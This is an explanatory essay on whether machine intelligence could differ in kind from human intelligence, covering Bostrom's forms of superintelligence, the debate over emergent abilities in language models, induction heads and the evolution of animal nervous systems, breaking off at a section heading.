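# Qualitative differences in machine intelligence: what they would consist of, and whether they come by design or as by-products

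## What it means to call a difference in intelligence qualitative

A qualitative difference in machine intelligence is a difference in what a system can do or learn at all with realistic resources, not only in how fast it works or how often it succeeds. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the idea when they ask whether future machines will only be faster and more numerous than today's, or will differ in kind from both today's machines and people. Some expect a difference in kind, which they variously attribute to scale, a new basic design, new ways of encoding information, or a machine's ability to monitor its own thinking. Others hold that no further difference in kind exists. Writers also disagree about whether engineers would produce such a change on purpose or discover it as a by-product of other work.

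### Speed, numbers and quality

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain people care about, and in chapter 3 he describes three forms. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), a paper on limiting machines to make them safer, quotes his definitions of these forms. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many general domains vastly exceeds that of any current system. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

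*Superintelligence 5*, a post for a reading group on the book, compares improving intelligence to improving as a baker, which can mean baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. Someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. Collectives need a task that splits into parts, and they spend effort on communication. The post concludes that a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective could, at least as well. Diversity of knowledge might be an exception, though a single fast mind could also try different approaches in turn. Speed and numbers are therefore more like each other than either is like quality.

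It is also the form with the least helpful definition, because the definition relies on the phrase "qualitatively smarter", which itself needs explaining. Bostrom admits that the concept is murky and approaches it through cases, including the gap between people and other animals and a condition called congenital amusia. People with amusia cannot hum or recognise a simple tune, although their minds work normally in most other respects. They lack specialised circuitry that more general brainpower would not replace. Bostrom infers that there may be talents no human has, and that a machine with no more computing power than a brain could gain enormously from having them. The inference is reasonable but loose, because amusia is evidence only that individual talents can be missing, not that there are valuable ones left for machines to find.

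A machine's intelligence can be qualitatively superior without being faster. The "artificial stupidity" paper proposes restricting a machine's memory, clock speed or electricity so that it is no more capable than an average person, but concedes that a machine held to human speed by its hardware could still be qualitatively superintelligent. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as the later book, had already distinguished processing speed and memory from better learning algorithms and architectures. (An architecture is the fixed plan of a system: its basic operations, its memory, and how information moves between its parts.) Bostrom called better algorithms and architectures "qualitative" advantages, and thought they were harder to predict and possibly more important.

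The book also distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which covers the tasks it can carry out as it stands, from its indirect reach, which adds whatever it could do after first building something better. Any of the three forms of superintelligence could in time create the other two, so their indirect reach is the same. Bostrom puts present-day humanity in the same class, supposing that people can eventually build some superintelligence. The forms differ in direct reach. Speed suits long chains of steps in which each step needs the one before, while collectives suit problems that can be divided. Quality would show in problems whose parts all depend on one another, so that nobody can solve or check them piece by piece. Bostrom doubts that the forms have a definite ranking, and calls quality the most capable only in a vague sense.

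If indirect reach is the measure, almost no qualitative differences remain, because people can do whatever a machine can do by building the machine. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, faces this problem when it defines superintelligence by comparison with people. It therefore requires the machine to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. These limits rule out the experts first inventing a superintelligence and giving it the task. Claims about differences in kind should likewise be about direct reach and state the resources allowed.

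### Degree and kind

In *Intellect* (reissued in 2020), the philosopher Mortimer Adler asks whether people differ in kind from other animals. For Adler, two things differ in kind if one has even a single property that the other lacks entirely. Two runways differ only in degree if one is longer, but a triangle and a circle differ in kind because a triangle has angles and a circle has none.

Adler then divides differences in kind into superficial and radical ones. A difference in kind is superficial if an underlying difference in degree explains it, and radical if none does. For example, a person can walk on ice, swim in water and inhale vapour, but these differences are superficial because all three are the same substance with different degrees of molecular motion. *Identity and "The Difference"* (Economos, 1968), a RAND Corporation paper, defines the superficial case more exactly as one in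 which two things lie on either side of a critical threshold in some continuous quantity, and their positions explain why only one has the property. A difference in kind can also be merely apparent, when the gap in degree is wide and no intermediate cases happen to be available.

"Superficial" is an unfortunate word for a qualitative difference that results from a difference in degree. Ice differs from water only superficially in this sense, yet only ice can hold up a skater. Likewise, if machines above some size could do what no smaller machine could, the people affected would have little reason to care that the cause was a difference in degree.

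A more serious complaint, from Economos, is that the definition is too easy to satisfy. By Adler's standard, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. Every physical object even differs radically from every other, since no two occupy the same place at the same time. Economos proposes restricting the properties that count. For intelligence, the natural restriction is to what a system can do and what it can learn.

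### Three tests for a difference in kind

One test for a qualitative difference is whether the system can do tasks that were infeasible before. For example, a person with a microscope can see a bacterium in a drop of pond water, which no number of people could see with the naked eye, however long they looked. Infeasible has to mean infeasible with realistic resources. A slow computer with unlimited time and memory could in principle run any program that a fast one can, so without that limit no system would pass the test.

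Speed alone can produce a new ability. If a computer needs two days to work out tomorrow's weather, the forecast is useless, but a computer four times as fast makes forecasting possible. This is another example of Adler's superficial difference, and such cases are one reason why people who agree about all the facts can still disagree about whether a change was qualitative.

One test that speed alone cannot pass is how the amount of work grows as problems get larger. Finding one name among a million in an unsorted list means reading half a million entries on average. If the list is alphabetical, a reader can open it in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat. Twenty looks are enough for a million names, and doubling the list adds one more. Sorting the list also takes work, but it only has to be done once. Someone who reads the unsorted list a thousand times faster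 will finish first on lists of up to about 30,000 names, but will fall further and further behind as lists grow beyond that. A larger constant gain in speed would raise that threshold, but the alphabetical method would still be faster on every list above it.

Genewein and colleagues also point out that adding computing power is ineffective against NP-hard problems, a class that includes many routing and scheduling puzzles, and that people usually rely on good heuristics and approximations instead. If each extra item doubles the work, for example, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time.

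The remaining test is whether the system can go on to learn things that its predecessor could not. Adler gives the example of a child who asks what a kindergarten is. Told that it is a place where children play together and learn, the child can use the word sensibly before ever seeing one. A child who could learn words only by having someone point at things might acquire a large vocabulary, but it would be limited to things people can point at. Learning from descriptions lets the child learn about anything other people can describe, including things too small or too abstract to perceive.

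The tests can give different results. A microscope makes new observations possible but does not improve its owner's capacity to learn. A better way of searching a list may make no practical difference while lists are short. The learning test is probably the most informative of the three, because a system that passes it will keep acquiring abilities that nobody has yet thought to measure. For the same reason, it is the hardest to apply when a system first appears.

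### Why sudden and qualitative are different things

A difference in kind can develop gradually, as it does when a child learns to read. Most children take a year or more, and no one can name the day on which a particular child became a reader, yet by the end the child can learn from books, so the result passes the learning test. People often treat a jump as the sign of a difference in kind, partly because of examples like freezing water, but these are a less useful guide because the change is both abrupt and qualitative.

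It is just as common for a gradual improvement to look like a qualitative change. Suppose an examiner gives credit for a ten-digit answer only when all ten digits are right, and a pupil's accuracy on each digit rises from 80 to 95 per cent. If the errors are independent, the share of fully correct answers rises from about 11 per cent (0.8 to the tenth power) to about 60 per cent. This looks like a breakthrough on a chart of exam results, although the pupil has only become somewhat more careful. Genewein and colleagues note that at least some apparent leaps in AI may likewise be artefacts of how performance is measured.

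Neither a smooth curve nor a jump in a score shows whether a difference in intelligence is qualitative. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, using the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. On that scale, a superintelligence is simply an agent with a much higher score. But an average can rise steadily while particular tasks go from impossible to possible, and Genewein and colleagues accept that real systems may be jagged, far ahead of people at some things and behind at others. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would be catastrophic, accept in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* that intelligence is not one number, but still think a qualitative gap could open between machines and people.

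### Designed, by-product and chance

How an advance came about is a separate question, and the word "accident" confuses it by covering both by-products and chance. Three ways across a park show the difference. A paved path is there by design, because somebody wanted a path and made one. A strip of bare earth across the lawn, worn by people who only wanted to reach the bus stop, is a by-product, a result of activity that aimed at something else. A tree that fell across the stream in a storm, and that people now use as a bridge, is there by chance.

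People would ordinarily call both the worn strip and the bridge accidents, because nobody intended them. But anyone who knew where the bus stop was could have predicted the worn strip, and a new bus stop would produce another. Nobody could have predicted or reproduced the fallen tree in this way. If advances in AI are by-products, more of the same work may well bring more of them, and an observer might learn where to look, but neither follows if they are luck.

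Whether a difference counts as designed or as a by-product also depends on whose aim is in question. Genewein and colleagues describe groups of AI agents that might together be far more capable than any member, and note that people could design such a group deliberately or that it could emerge from a market in AI services. In the market case, the collective intelligence would be a by-product even though every buyer and seller acts on purpose, because none of them aimed to produce it. Many real cases will be mixed, with someone discovering an effect by accident and others then spending years deliberately refining it.

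### How a language model works

The systems at the centre of these disputes are language models, programs that continue a text by predicting what comes next. A very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, determine a model's predictions. A computer sets these values during training, rather than engineers setting them by hand. It runs the model on an enormous body of text and compares the prediction at each point with the word, or fragment of a word, that actually followed. The training loss measures how bad the predictions were. If the model gave the true continuation a probability of one half, the loss at that point is 1 bit. At one quarter it is 2 bits, and at one eighth it is 3. The computer then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this a vast number of times.

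Most current models use an architecture called the transformer, which compares each piece of a text with the pieces before it. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so a text twice as long needs four times as many. Genewein and colleagues point to alternatives, such as Mamba and S4, whose computation grows only in proportion to length. Such a design would pass the growth test if it did the same job as well as a transformer.

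After learning to predict text, a model goes through further training. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Genewein and colleagues, these later stages have over the past year begun to use as much compute as the original text prediction, or more. Compute also matters after training. Many models write a chain of thought, intermediate text that the model reads back before it answers, and a longer chain means more calculation on one question.

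A model's parameters are frozen when training ends, so in use it can respond to its input but does not keep changing its parameters. Genewein and colleagues count attempts to lift this restriction as "evolutions" of the present method, and reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture or training procedure. Their distinction is about engineering and need not match a difference in kind. A model that kept learning for years after its release might pass the learning test without a paradigm shift.

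## The view that enough of the same becomes different

The simplest account of a difference in kind is that a brain or machine gets larger, or slightly better at what it already does, and at some point starts doing things it could not do before. In Adler's terms, this would be a superficial difference in kind, because a difference in degree would explain it. But people who hold this view think it explains the largest observed gap in intelligence, the one between humans and other apes, and some expect machines to open another.

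### Critical mass

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave an early analogy for such a threshold in his reply to Ada Lovelace. She had written a century before that a computing machine can only do what people tell it to. Turing granted that a machine might respond to an idea for a while and then fall quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He then compared the idea to a neutron entering an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, but in a large enough one it grows until it destroys the pile.

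A neutron that hits a uranium atom can split it, and the split releases more neutrons. Whether the chain reaction dies out depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If the figure is 0.99, one neutron leads to 0.99 in the next generation, about 0.98 in the one after, and so on, and the whole chain adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 neutrons. If the figure is 1.01, the total grows without limit. After 1,000 generations there are about 21,000 neutrons for every one at the start (1.01 to the power of 1,000). An engineer can get from 0.99 to 1.01 by adding a little more uranium. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same example in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* and point out that the neutrons above the threshold are the same as those below it.

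Turing thought that most human minds were subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to one produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a small proportion were supercritical and could turn one idea into a whole theory, while animals seemed "very definitely subcritical". He asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine, but did not claim to have shown that it was possible. He described this passage and one other as "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments.

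A nuclear pile has a threshold because neutrons produce more neutrons. Adding memory to a pocket calculator will never set off a chain reaction, because its answers do not help it produce more answers. Anyone who uses the analogy therefore has to say what multiplies. For Turing it was ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider AI systems that build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. Growth continues only while each neutron, idea or system produces more than one other on average, and in a real pile the fuel eventually runs out.

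### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and Soares think our ancestors crossed at least one threshold. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same large parts, including a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and people have no extra engineering module to explain why only they have reached the moon. The wiring differs somewhat and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed, but the most obvious difference is that a human brain is three or four times as large, a size it reached gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that slow, steady changes to one kind of brain opened an enormous gap in a short time by evolutionary standards, and that the same can probably happen with machines.

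Cell counts by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel support the anatomical premise. She dissolves brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, counts the nuclei in a small sample and multiplies up. In *The human brain in numbers* (2009), she puts the human total at about 86 billion neurons, close to what one would expect of an ordinary primate brain enlarged to that size. Her estimate for a chimpanzee is about a third as many. But the total cannot be the whole explanation, because elephants have more neurons than people. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues later counted about 257 billion in the brain of an African elephant, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, with under 6 billion in the cerebral cortex, compared with about 16 billion in a human cortex. So if having more neurons made people different, where those neurons were and how they were arranged also mattered.

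The psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi extend the argument to behaviour in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024). Other researchers have inferred that people have special faculties from tests that people pass and other animals fail. Cantlon and Piantadosi object that such tests also demand more memory and attention, so an animal might fail for lack of general capacity. For example, a learner who forgets the start of a sequence before it ends cannot discover that the first and last items always match. They argue that differences in kind arose as brains became able to process more information. This would be a threshold without a chain reaction, since a learner needs a certain amount of memory to represent the matching rule.

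It is hard to say how much one lineage can show. Other things besides brain size changed on the way to modern humans, and nobody can rerun the process with the size increase alone. The evidence shows that a huge gap in ability does not require a visibly different kind of brain, but it does not establish that the increase in size produced the gap.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, accepts that the gap between chimpanzees and humans is large but thinks it is a poor guide to machines. In the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano points out that evolution selected chimpanzees for living and reproducing as chimpanzees, which has little to do with science, technology or the accumulation of culture. Some fairly simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at science, but there was hardly any selection pressure for them. AI developers are trying to build useful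 systems all along, so they should find the simple changes early, and the machine just before any threshold should already be quite good.

This reply works to the extent that developers select for an ability. They train language models to predict text and then to score well on tasks that somebody has thought to set. An ability that contributes little to either could go neglected, as science did in chimpanzees, until a change introduced for another reason made it possible. Christiano's argument therefore makes a sudden gap less likely in coding or mathematics, where developers constantly measure progress, than in abilities that nobody is tracking.

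A different reply is that the achievements in the comparison belong to groups rather than to individual brains. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people became dominant mainly through culture, the stock of techniques that each generation learns from the last. He describes European explorers who starved where local people lived comfortably, because intelligence was no substitute for knowing how to prepare the local plants. He also cites experiments in which two-year-olds did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from a demonstration.

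A small difference in copying could become a large difference in culture, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each generation of a group forgets 10 per cent of its techniques and invents one new one. The stock levels off at ten, where the group forgets one technique for every one it invents. If a slightly better memory or more patient teaching cuts forgetting to 1 per cent, the stock levels off at a hundred, although the group is no more inventive than before. Suppose also that existing techniques help people to invent others. Once each technique leads to new ones faster than the group forgets old ones, the stock keeps growing, as the number of neutrons does in Turing's pile above its critical size.

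The cultural reply therefore moves the threshold from the brain to the group. That changes the implications for AI, because a language model learns from humanity's accumulated writing and does not have to build a culture from nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language and science may have been thresholds for people but need not be for machines that have had some of both from the start. They suggest other candidates, such as long-term memory and the ability to keep learning, or a mixture of factors that all have to be good enough at once, and say that nobody knows where the thresholds are. Their argument is a good reason not to assume that steady inputs will produce steady results, but it is compatible with almost any course of events, so the human case alone cannot settle much about machines.

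### Abilities that appear with size

Language models allow a more direct test, because developers have built much the same design at very different sizes. OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Yudkowsky and Soares quote an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, which would make it about a thousand times larger than GPT-2, released four years earlier. By comparison, the human brain is only three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's. If growth alone can produce differences in kind, language models should show signs of it.

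In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected what looked like such signs. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. With increasing scale, the score stays near what random guessing would achieve until models reach some size, then rises well above it. This was surprising because the training loss falls smoothly as models grow, along curves called scaling laws, which researchers have checked over a more than ten-million-fold range.

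Addition is the standard example. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), tested models by few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new problem for the model to solve. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) describes the results for three-digit addition. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1 per cent of the time. A model with 13 billion parameters scored 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent. There was no model between those two sizes to test, so the apparent leap covers a thirteenfold increase in size.

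The Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is a better example for the view that quantity is enough. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one solved example. Its developers suspected that its design was at fault, and suggested that a model able to read text in both directions might do better. But Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, which also read in one direction only, failed with 62 billion parameters and succeeded with 540 billion, without this change in design.

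Some techniques also helped only models above a certain size. Asking a model to write out a chain of thought improved its answers to mathematical word problems only at around 100 billion parameters. Training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, but improved a model with about 100 billion. But other researchers soon got the same benefit from instruction training in much smaller models that used a different version of the transformer. Wei and colleagues therefore warn that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed, and may fall with better data or better training.

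The model size needed for arithmetic has fallen by more than a factor of ten. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a study of how models add, found that Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, got every problem right on a test of simple addition. But Meta trained it on about fifty times as much text as was used for GPT-3, and with somewhat more total compute, so "enough of the same" can mean enough training as well as enough parameters.

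### Whether the measurement makes the jump

The best-known objection comes from Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, who argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. As with the pupil's ten-digit answers, all-or-nothing marking can make steady improvement look like a breakthrough.

The effect grows with the length of the answer. For a 20-token answer (a token is a word or part of a word), the same calculation raises the accuracy on each token to the twentieth power.

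| Accuracy on each token | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | about 1 in a million |
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

As accuracy rises, the average number of errors falls in proportion, with no threshold, but the share of perfect answers stays close to zero for most of the way and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed to correct an answer, and the improvement then looked largely gradual instead of sudden. They also generated more test questions and found that small models that had seemed to score zero were occasionally right.

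The same reasoning fits the addition scores quite well. If sums have four digits and the errors are independent, total scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent imply accuracies of about 32, 53 and 95 per cent on each digit. Accuracy per digit would have risen by 21 points when the model doubled in size, from 6 to 13 billion parameters, and by another 42 points over the next thirteenfold increase. So the improvement in accuracy per digit was, if anything, slowing down where the total score seemed to take off. Errors in real sums are not independent, because carrying links each digit to its neighbour, but the calculation shows that these well-known scores need not reflect much of a jump in the underlying ability.

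An even simpler version applies to tests that a model either passes or fails. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, uses a hidden score that rises with the logarithm of size, *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, and counts a success whenever *z* exceeds some threshold. The measured ability switches from 0 to 1 at a single size, even though *z* rises smoothly.

In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) find the objection less conclusive than it seems. They doubt that token edit distance measures arithmetic. If the correct answer is 9724 and a model writes 2724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also criticise Schaeffer and colleagues for plotting some results on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 look modest. The criticism of edit distance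 is fair but does little to weaken the objection, which claimed only that something relevant improves smoothly, and the number of correct digits is surely relevant.

The scoring explanation is harder to apply to tasks that don't require a long answer. Wei and colleagues had already considered it and thought it incomplete, because emergent abilities also appeared in multiple-choice tests, where a model can't lose credit for one error in a long answer. Berti and colleagues add that performance on a few tasks, including French-to-English translation and questions about the periodic table, jumped even under scores that give partial credit.

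Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a change is gradual, it can still be a difference in kind. Someone who can easily check answers can run a model repeatedly until it succeeds. At 80 per cent accuracy per token, a perfect 20-token answer turns up about once in 87 attempts, which is practical for an important problem. At 50 per cent it takes about a million attempts, and at 20 per cent about a hundred trillion. A smooth rise in accuracy therefore makes an infeasible task feasible with realistic resources. The objection is strong evidence against the claim that such changes are unpredictable in principle, but it hardly weakens the claim that enough of the same becomes different.

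### Induction heads

Many of the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list may depend on one more general ability. Lu and colleagues (2023), whose work Berti and colleagues describe, gave 22 tasks to models from four families without solved examples in the prompts. The supposedly emergent abilities disappeared on all but two tasks, a test of factual knowledge and a test of grammar. Lu and colleagues concluded that what had grown with size was in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without any change to its parameters. The finding may not extend to later models, which do a great deal without examples. Still, it makes the origin of in-context learning worth knowing.

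Olsson and colleagues at the company Anthropic had traced part of it to a specific mechanism (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that select earlier positions in a text and copy information from them. Suppose a story mentions a woman named Ilse Varga and, some pages later, reaches the name Ilse again. Her full name never appeared in the training text, so general word frequencies don't help the model predict "Varga". But a head in an early layer has attached to each word a record of the word before it, so "Varga" is marked as following "Ilse". A head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds the word with that mark and makes the model more likely to predict it. The procedure works for any pair of words, including ones that never appeared in the training text.

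Models acquire induction heads abruptly. Kendiukhov (2025) recounts in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers at successive stages of training. All those with more than one layer went through the same change after training on between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The researchers measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th, which shows how much the model gains from more preceding text. Before the change the gain was under 0.15 nats, meaning that the extra context raised the probability the model gave the correct token by a factor of less than 1.2 on average. Afterwards the gain was about 0.4 nats, or a factor of about 1.5, whatever the size of the model.

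The scoring objection does not apply here, because loss is continuous and reflects every small improvement. There is also experimental evidence that the mechanism caused the gain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes how Olsson and colleagues altered the attention calculation so that each position automatically carried some information about the token before it. An induction head could then work with one layer instead of two. One-layer models, which otherwise never made the change, now acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training.

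Induction heads are probably the clearest case of a qualitative change from more of the same, and they pass the learning test, since a model that has them can pick up regularities it never encountered in training. But the change came from training on more text, not from making the model larger. Two layers were enough, and researchers removed even that requirement by changing the design. More training produced induction heads only in models whose architecture could support them.

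Behaviour can change suddenly even when the underlying parts change gradually. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues (2024) in which many heads gradually became induction heads, and only their combined effect was sharp. Something similar happens in grokking, where a small network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then fairly quickly gets them right. Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed networks that had learned a form of modular addition (like adding hours on a clock) and found that the general method had been developing throughout the period without visible progress. Performance jumped when that method had become dominant and the network lost what it had memorised.

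### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Later work has not settled the original question and has made it look too coarse. One reason is that an average can change smoothly while many of its parts change suddenly. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue that models undergo breakthroughs throughout training, but at different times for different skills, so the breakthroughs are hidden in the total loss. They split each change in the loss by training example and by the direction in which the parameters had moved, then grouped examples that improved at the same time.

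Kangaslahti and colleagues tried this on a small model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions. When they also split the loss by direction, they recovered the skill of carrying, which the ordinary curves had hidden. This even finer measurement revealed distinct steps in three-digit addition, the usual example of a jump that better measurement smooths out.

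Other researchers have looked for jumps with continuous measures, and some have found them. Berti and colleagues report that Du and colleagues (2024) tracked models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training and scored them on the probability they gave to the correct option in multiple-choice exams. Performance stayed near chance until the training loss fell below a certain value, and then climbed. That value was about the same for all three sizes, which suggests that performance depends on how well a model has learned to predict text, and that adding parameters is only one way to improve this. The models covered a limited range of sizes, so the pattern might not hold for much larger ones.

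Gu and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced a jump. They mixed invented biographies into a large body of ordinary web text and measured how well models of different sizes learned the biographical facts. Below a certain size the models learned almost none of them, and above it they learned most. The same jump occurred when the researchers kept the size fixed and increased the share of biographies. Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, which is best used where it reduces the loss most. In a small model that means learning more common material, while a larger model has capacity left for rare facts. The transitions appeared in the loss itself, and they came from this competition for capacity, without a chain reaction.

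Berti and colleagues describe contrary evidence from a study by Sun and Wang (2025) of more than 5,000 models on a public leaderboard. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the sharp rise that Wei and colleagues had described. Scores changed gradually with size, and on some of the harder tests they became erratic or declined among the largest models. This is useful evidence about what a buyer can expect from a larger model chosen at random, but weaker evidence about what happens within one family. The models differ in their data and training, so each may have its threshold at a different size, and averaging sharp rises that occur at different sizes produces a gradual one. A 2026 study of random seeds found that luck in training can also blur a sharp rise or create one.

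Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model of only 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time, and report an abrupt shift during training from fragments to complete words. The ordinary loss curve did not show it. They chose their measures to detect this kind of change, so the result needs repeating on other texts, but it fits other evidence that sharp transitions are not limited to very large models.

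Some writers think the argument over scoring is beside the point. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík, in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), holds that the abilities are emergent, whatever the shape of the performance curve, because they belong to the network as a whole and nobody can derive them from the simple arithmetic of its units. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, also disregard the curve, but would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where a network forms a new and simpler internal description of its task. Neither position requires an emergent ability to appear suddenly. Havlík's sets a low bar, however, since a pocket calculator's ability to add also belongs to the whole device and not to any single transistor.

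By November 2026, Barez and colleagues had concluded in their survey that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. Researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in the internal workings of models during a single training run. They do not yet know which jumps in behaviour correspond to a real change inside the model. Wei and colleagues listed 137 emergent abilities, and Berti and colleagues note that researchers have begun to connect only a handful of them to an internal mechanism.

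## The view that a new architecture makes the difference

One-layer transformers never acquired induction heads, however much text they were trained on, until researchers changed the design. According to the architectural view, such cases are typical, because some designs cannot reach certain abilities at any realistic size or amount of training, and those abilities appear only after the design changes. The biological argument for this view comes from the evolution of nervous systems. The mathematical argument comes from computer scientists' attempts to prove what a given kind of network can and cannot compute.

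### Five kinds of nervous system

Barron, Halina and Klein argue in *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (2023) that animal minds evolved mostly gradually, but with a few major transitions, each of which was a change in architecture. Earlier writers had instead picked out new abilities, such as language, imagination or flexible associative learning. Barron and colleagues think such lists favour abilities that impress people, particularly those only people have. They also argue that if a new ability helped animals at once, ordinary natural selection explains it, but if it only helped their distant descendants, its first appearance is a mystery, because evolution cannot plan ahead.

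They look instead at control flow, the order in which a system's operations run and what decides that order. The simplest architecture they describe is decentralised, as in the hydra, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish that has a net of nerve cells and no brain. Its sensory cells act on nearby muscles. An animal with this architecture can learn to stop reacting to a repeated harmless touch. Sea anemones, which have the same kind of nervous system, also learn simple associations.

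Flatworms and nematodes have a centralised architecture. A brain in the head collects signals from several senses and sends commands to the body, mostly in one direction. These worms can therefore learn from combinations of senses and respond differently in different contexts. Barron and colleagues think that complex bodies with limbs are possible only with this design.

In an insect's brain, later stages also send signals back to earlier ones, which makes the architecture recurrent. A signal can keep circulating after its cause has gone, so an insect has a working memory and can learn that one event followed another after a gap. It can also use a copy of its own movement commands to cancel the effect of the movement on what it sees.

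Vertebrates and cephalopods such as the octopus have what Barron and colleagues call a laminated architecture, in which several recurrent systems run in parallel and affect one another. In a mammal, one system selects a goal while another refines the movement needed to reach it, and with practice some control shifts from the cortex to the cerebellum. Animals with this architecture can predict the results of their actions over several timescales. Because more than one pathway contributes to the same task, one can take on a new function without the animal losing the old one.

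The last architecture is reflective, and humans are the example. In computer science, a reflective program can read and change its own code. Similarly, a person can represent how they are doing a task and then change the procedure, an ability that overlaps with what psychologists call metacognition. Language extends this ability because one person's instruction can alter the control flow in another. Barron and colleagues take no position on whether reflection or language came first.

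The boundaries between these types are not entirely sharp. A nematode's brain has some feedback connections, but Barron and colleagues class it as centralised because the overall flow runs one way. In Adler's terms, the difference between a worm's brain and an insect's may be a superficial difference in kind, based on a difference in the amount of feedback.

### Efficiency first, abilities later

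Barron and colleagues avoid their own dilemma by arguing that each architecture spread because it did existing jobs with fewer resources. Brains use a lot of energy. The human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. Any change that saves energy or wiring therefore has an immediate advantage, whatever it later makes possible.

A nerve net carries messages across a large body faster than drifting chemicals do. A central brain saves wiring. Connecting every pair among 20 organs takes 190 links, whereas connecting each organ to the brain takes 20, plus one for each organ added. Feedback saves nerve cells because an animal can send a signal through the same cells several times instead of growing a new layer for each stage of processing. Immediately after such a change, a lineage "may not have gained any new cognitive functions at all", but the change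 alters which abilities its descendants can evolve.

On this account, the new abilities were by-products of selection for efficiency. An observer at the time would have seen an animal doing much the same things with less energy, so the ability test would have missed the difference at first. The learning test comes closer to detecting it, although here the learner is a lineage over many generations as well as an individual animal.

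Barron and colleagues offer only "how possibly" explanations, because brains do not fossilise. Such explanations describe how a change could have happened and leave others to test whether it did. They also work out the savings in detail only for the first three architectures. The by-product explanation is therefore least developed for lamination and reflection, the changes most relevant to the gap between people and other animals.

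They also argue that the five architectures form a tree of descent rather than a ladder. Each depends on earlier ones, but none is better in general. A nematode survives damage that would cripple an animal with a more complex brain. Honeybees find their way around after a few short learning flights, and a small, short-lived animal would gain little from more flexibility. Recurrent networks save energy but need more training before they are useful.

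The count of five also depends on where one starts and how finely one divides the changes. For example, Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, adds a "transition zero", in which unspecialised cells coordinated a body's behaviour before any animal had neurons. This addition is compatible with the original account.

### What a transformer of fixed depth can compute

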